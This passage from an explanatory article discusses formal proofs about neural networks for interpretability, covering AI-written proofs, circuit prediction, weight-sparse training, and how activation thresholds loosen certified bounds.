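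*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* names the difficulty of writing proofs by hand as the key bottleneck for larger models, and AI systems may remove part of that bottleneck. In early 2025, Gross already considered the best models good enough to write long but simple proofs about software, especially when they could read a proof assistant's error messages. He regarded the remaining problems as engineering. Proofs about software are typically 10 to 100 times longer than the code, so a proof about Linux, which has 30 million lines, might need up to 3 billion lines. Proof assistants can also be extremely slow. In his doctoral work, Gross calculated that checking one proof would take over 4,000 millennia.

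Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write formal proofs for their method. Lean 4 has checked each step they added to an existing verifier, but they assume that the verifier itself is sound.

Finding an explanation that makes an argument short is harder than writing down a known argument. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) approaches the harder task by training a neural network to predict which connections in a transformer belong to a circuit. In the median of 16 cases not seen in training, the network scored a connection from the true circuit higher than one from outside it about 95% of the time.

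The test networks were semi-synthetic, with circuits known by construction. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers. A compact proof might help because a wrong explanation gives a low bound, which one can see without knowing the right circuit. But the predictor outputs only a list of connections, which, as Gross said of SAE circuits, doesn't specify how a program should calculate anything.

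### Changing the model to suit the proof

Developers can also train models to be easier to explain. Weight-sparse training, which Barez and colleagues list among the methods for "interpretability by design", forces most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the circuits in such models are easier to understand. Ladner and Althoff cite that paper to support their point that tracing circuits in the model itself does not yet scale to frontier language models.

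Sparse weights should also reduce how much small errors can add up. For a product of four dense matrices of width 32, the worst case was 181 times the typical sum. If each row keeps only 4 of its 32 entries, in random positions, each sum has eight terms on average, and the worst case is about three times the typical size. A program could then ignore the signs of the terms and still get a reasonable bound. However, a network this sparse might not be able to learn the task, and a proof would still have to deal with the nonlinear layers.

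*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fits scaling laws to models with a built-in module for concepts, to test whether the models still improve predictably with more compute and whether measures of their interpretability improve too. If interpretable models fell far behind other models as they grew, few developers would use them.

Models that are easy to interpret can be hard to verify. Many recent dictionaries set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, or keep only the strongest few features. Both rules keep the list of active features short, but Ladner and Althoff found that they also loosen the certified bounds. With a threshold, unlike with a plain ReLU, a tiny change in the input can make a feature jump from zero to a large value, and the verifier has to allow for both.

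Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs, but he thinks it could work only where the stakes are high enough that people will make large sacrifices and change the model until they can prove things about it. Even then, he expects the work to be very difficult. He doesn't think it will happen for models as companies deploy them now, unless the "proof" amounts to running the model on every input and skipping a few near-duplicates.

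This brings Gross close to the sceptics. ARC considers proof too strict for large networks, and Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Gross does not predict otherwise for unmodified models. The disagreement is about modified ones. Ladner and Althoff's special training and the crosscoder penalty don't settle it, because both changed the dictionary but not the language model.

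For guarantees in critical systems, Gross would mostly avoid the problem. He would have a general model write a small program for the task and prove that the program is safe. If no ordinary program could do the job, he would simplify the network, extract the principles it uses, and have an AI system write a new version that follows them but is easier to prove things about. Filan objected that people still land aircraft and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody has written software that does these jobs as well. Gross replied that such cases might need AI systems that can perform the task and understand their own method well enough to explain why the result is safe.
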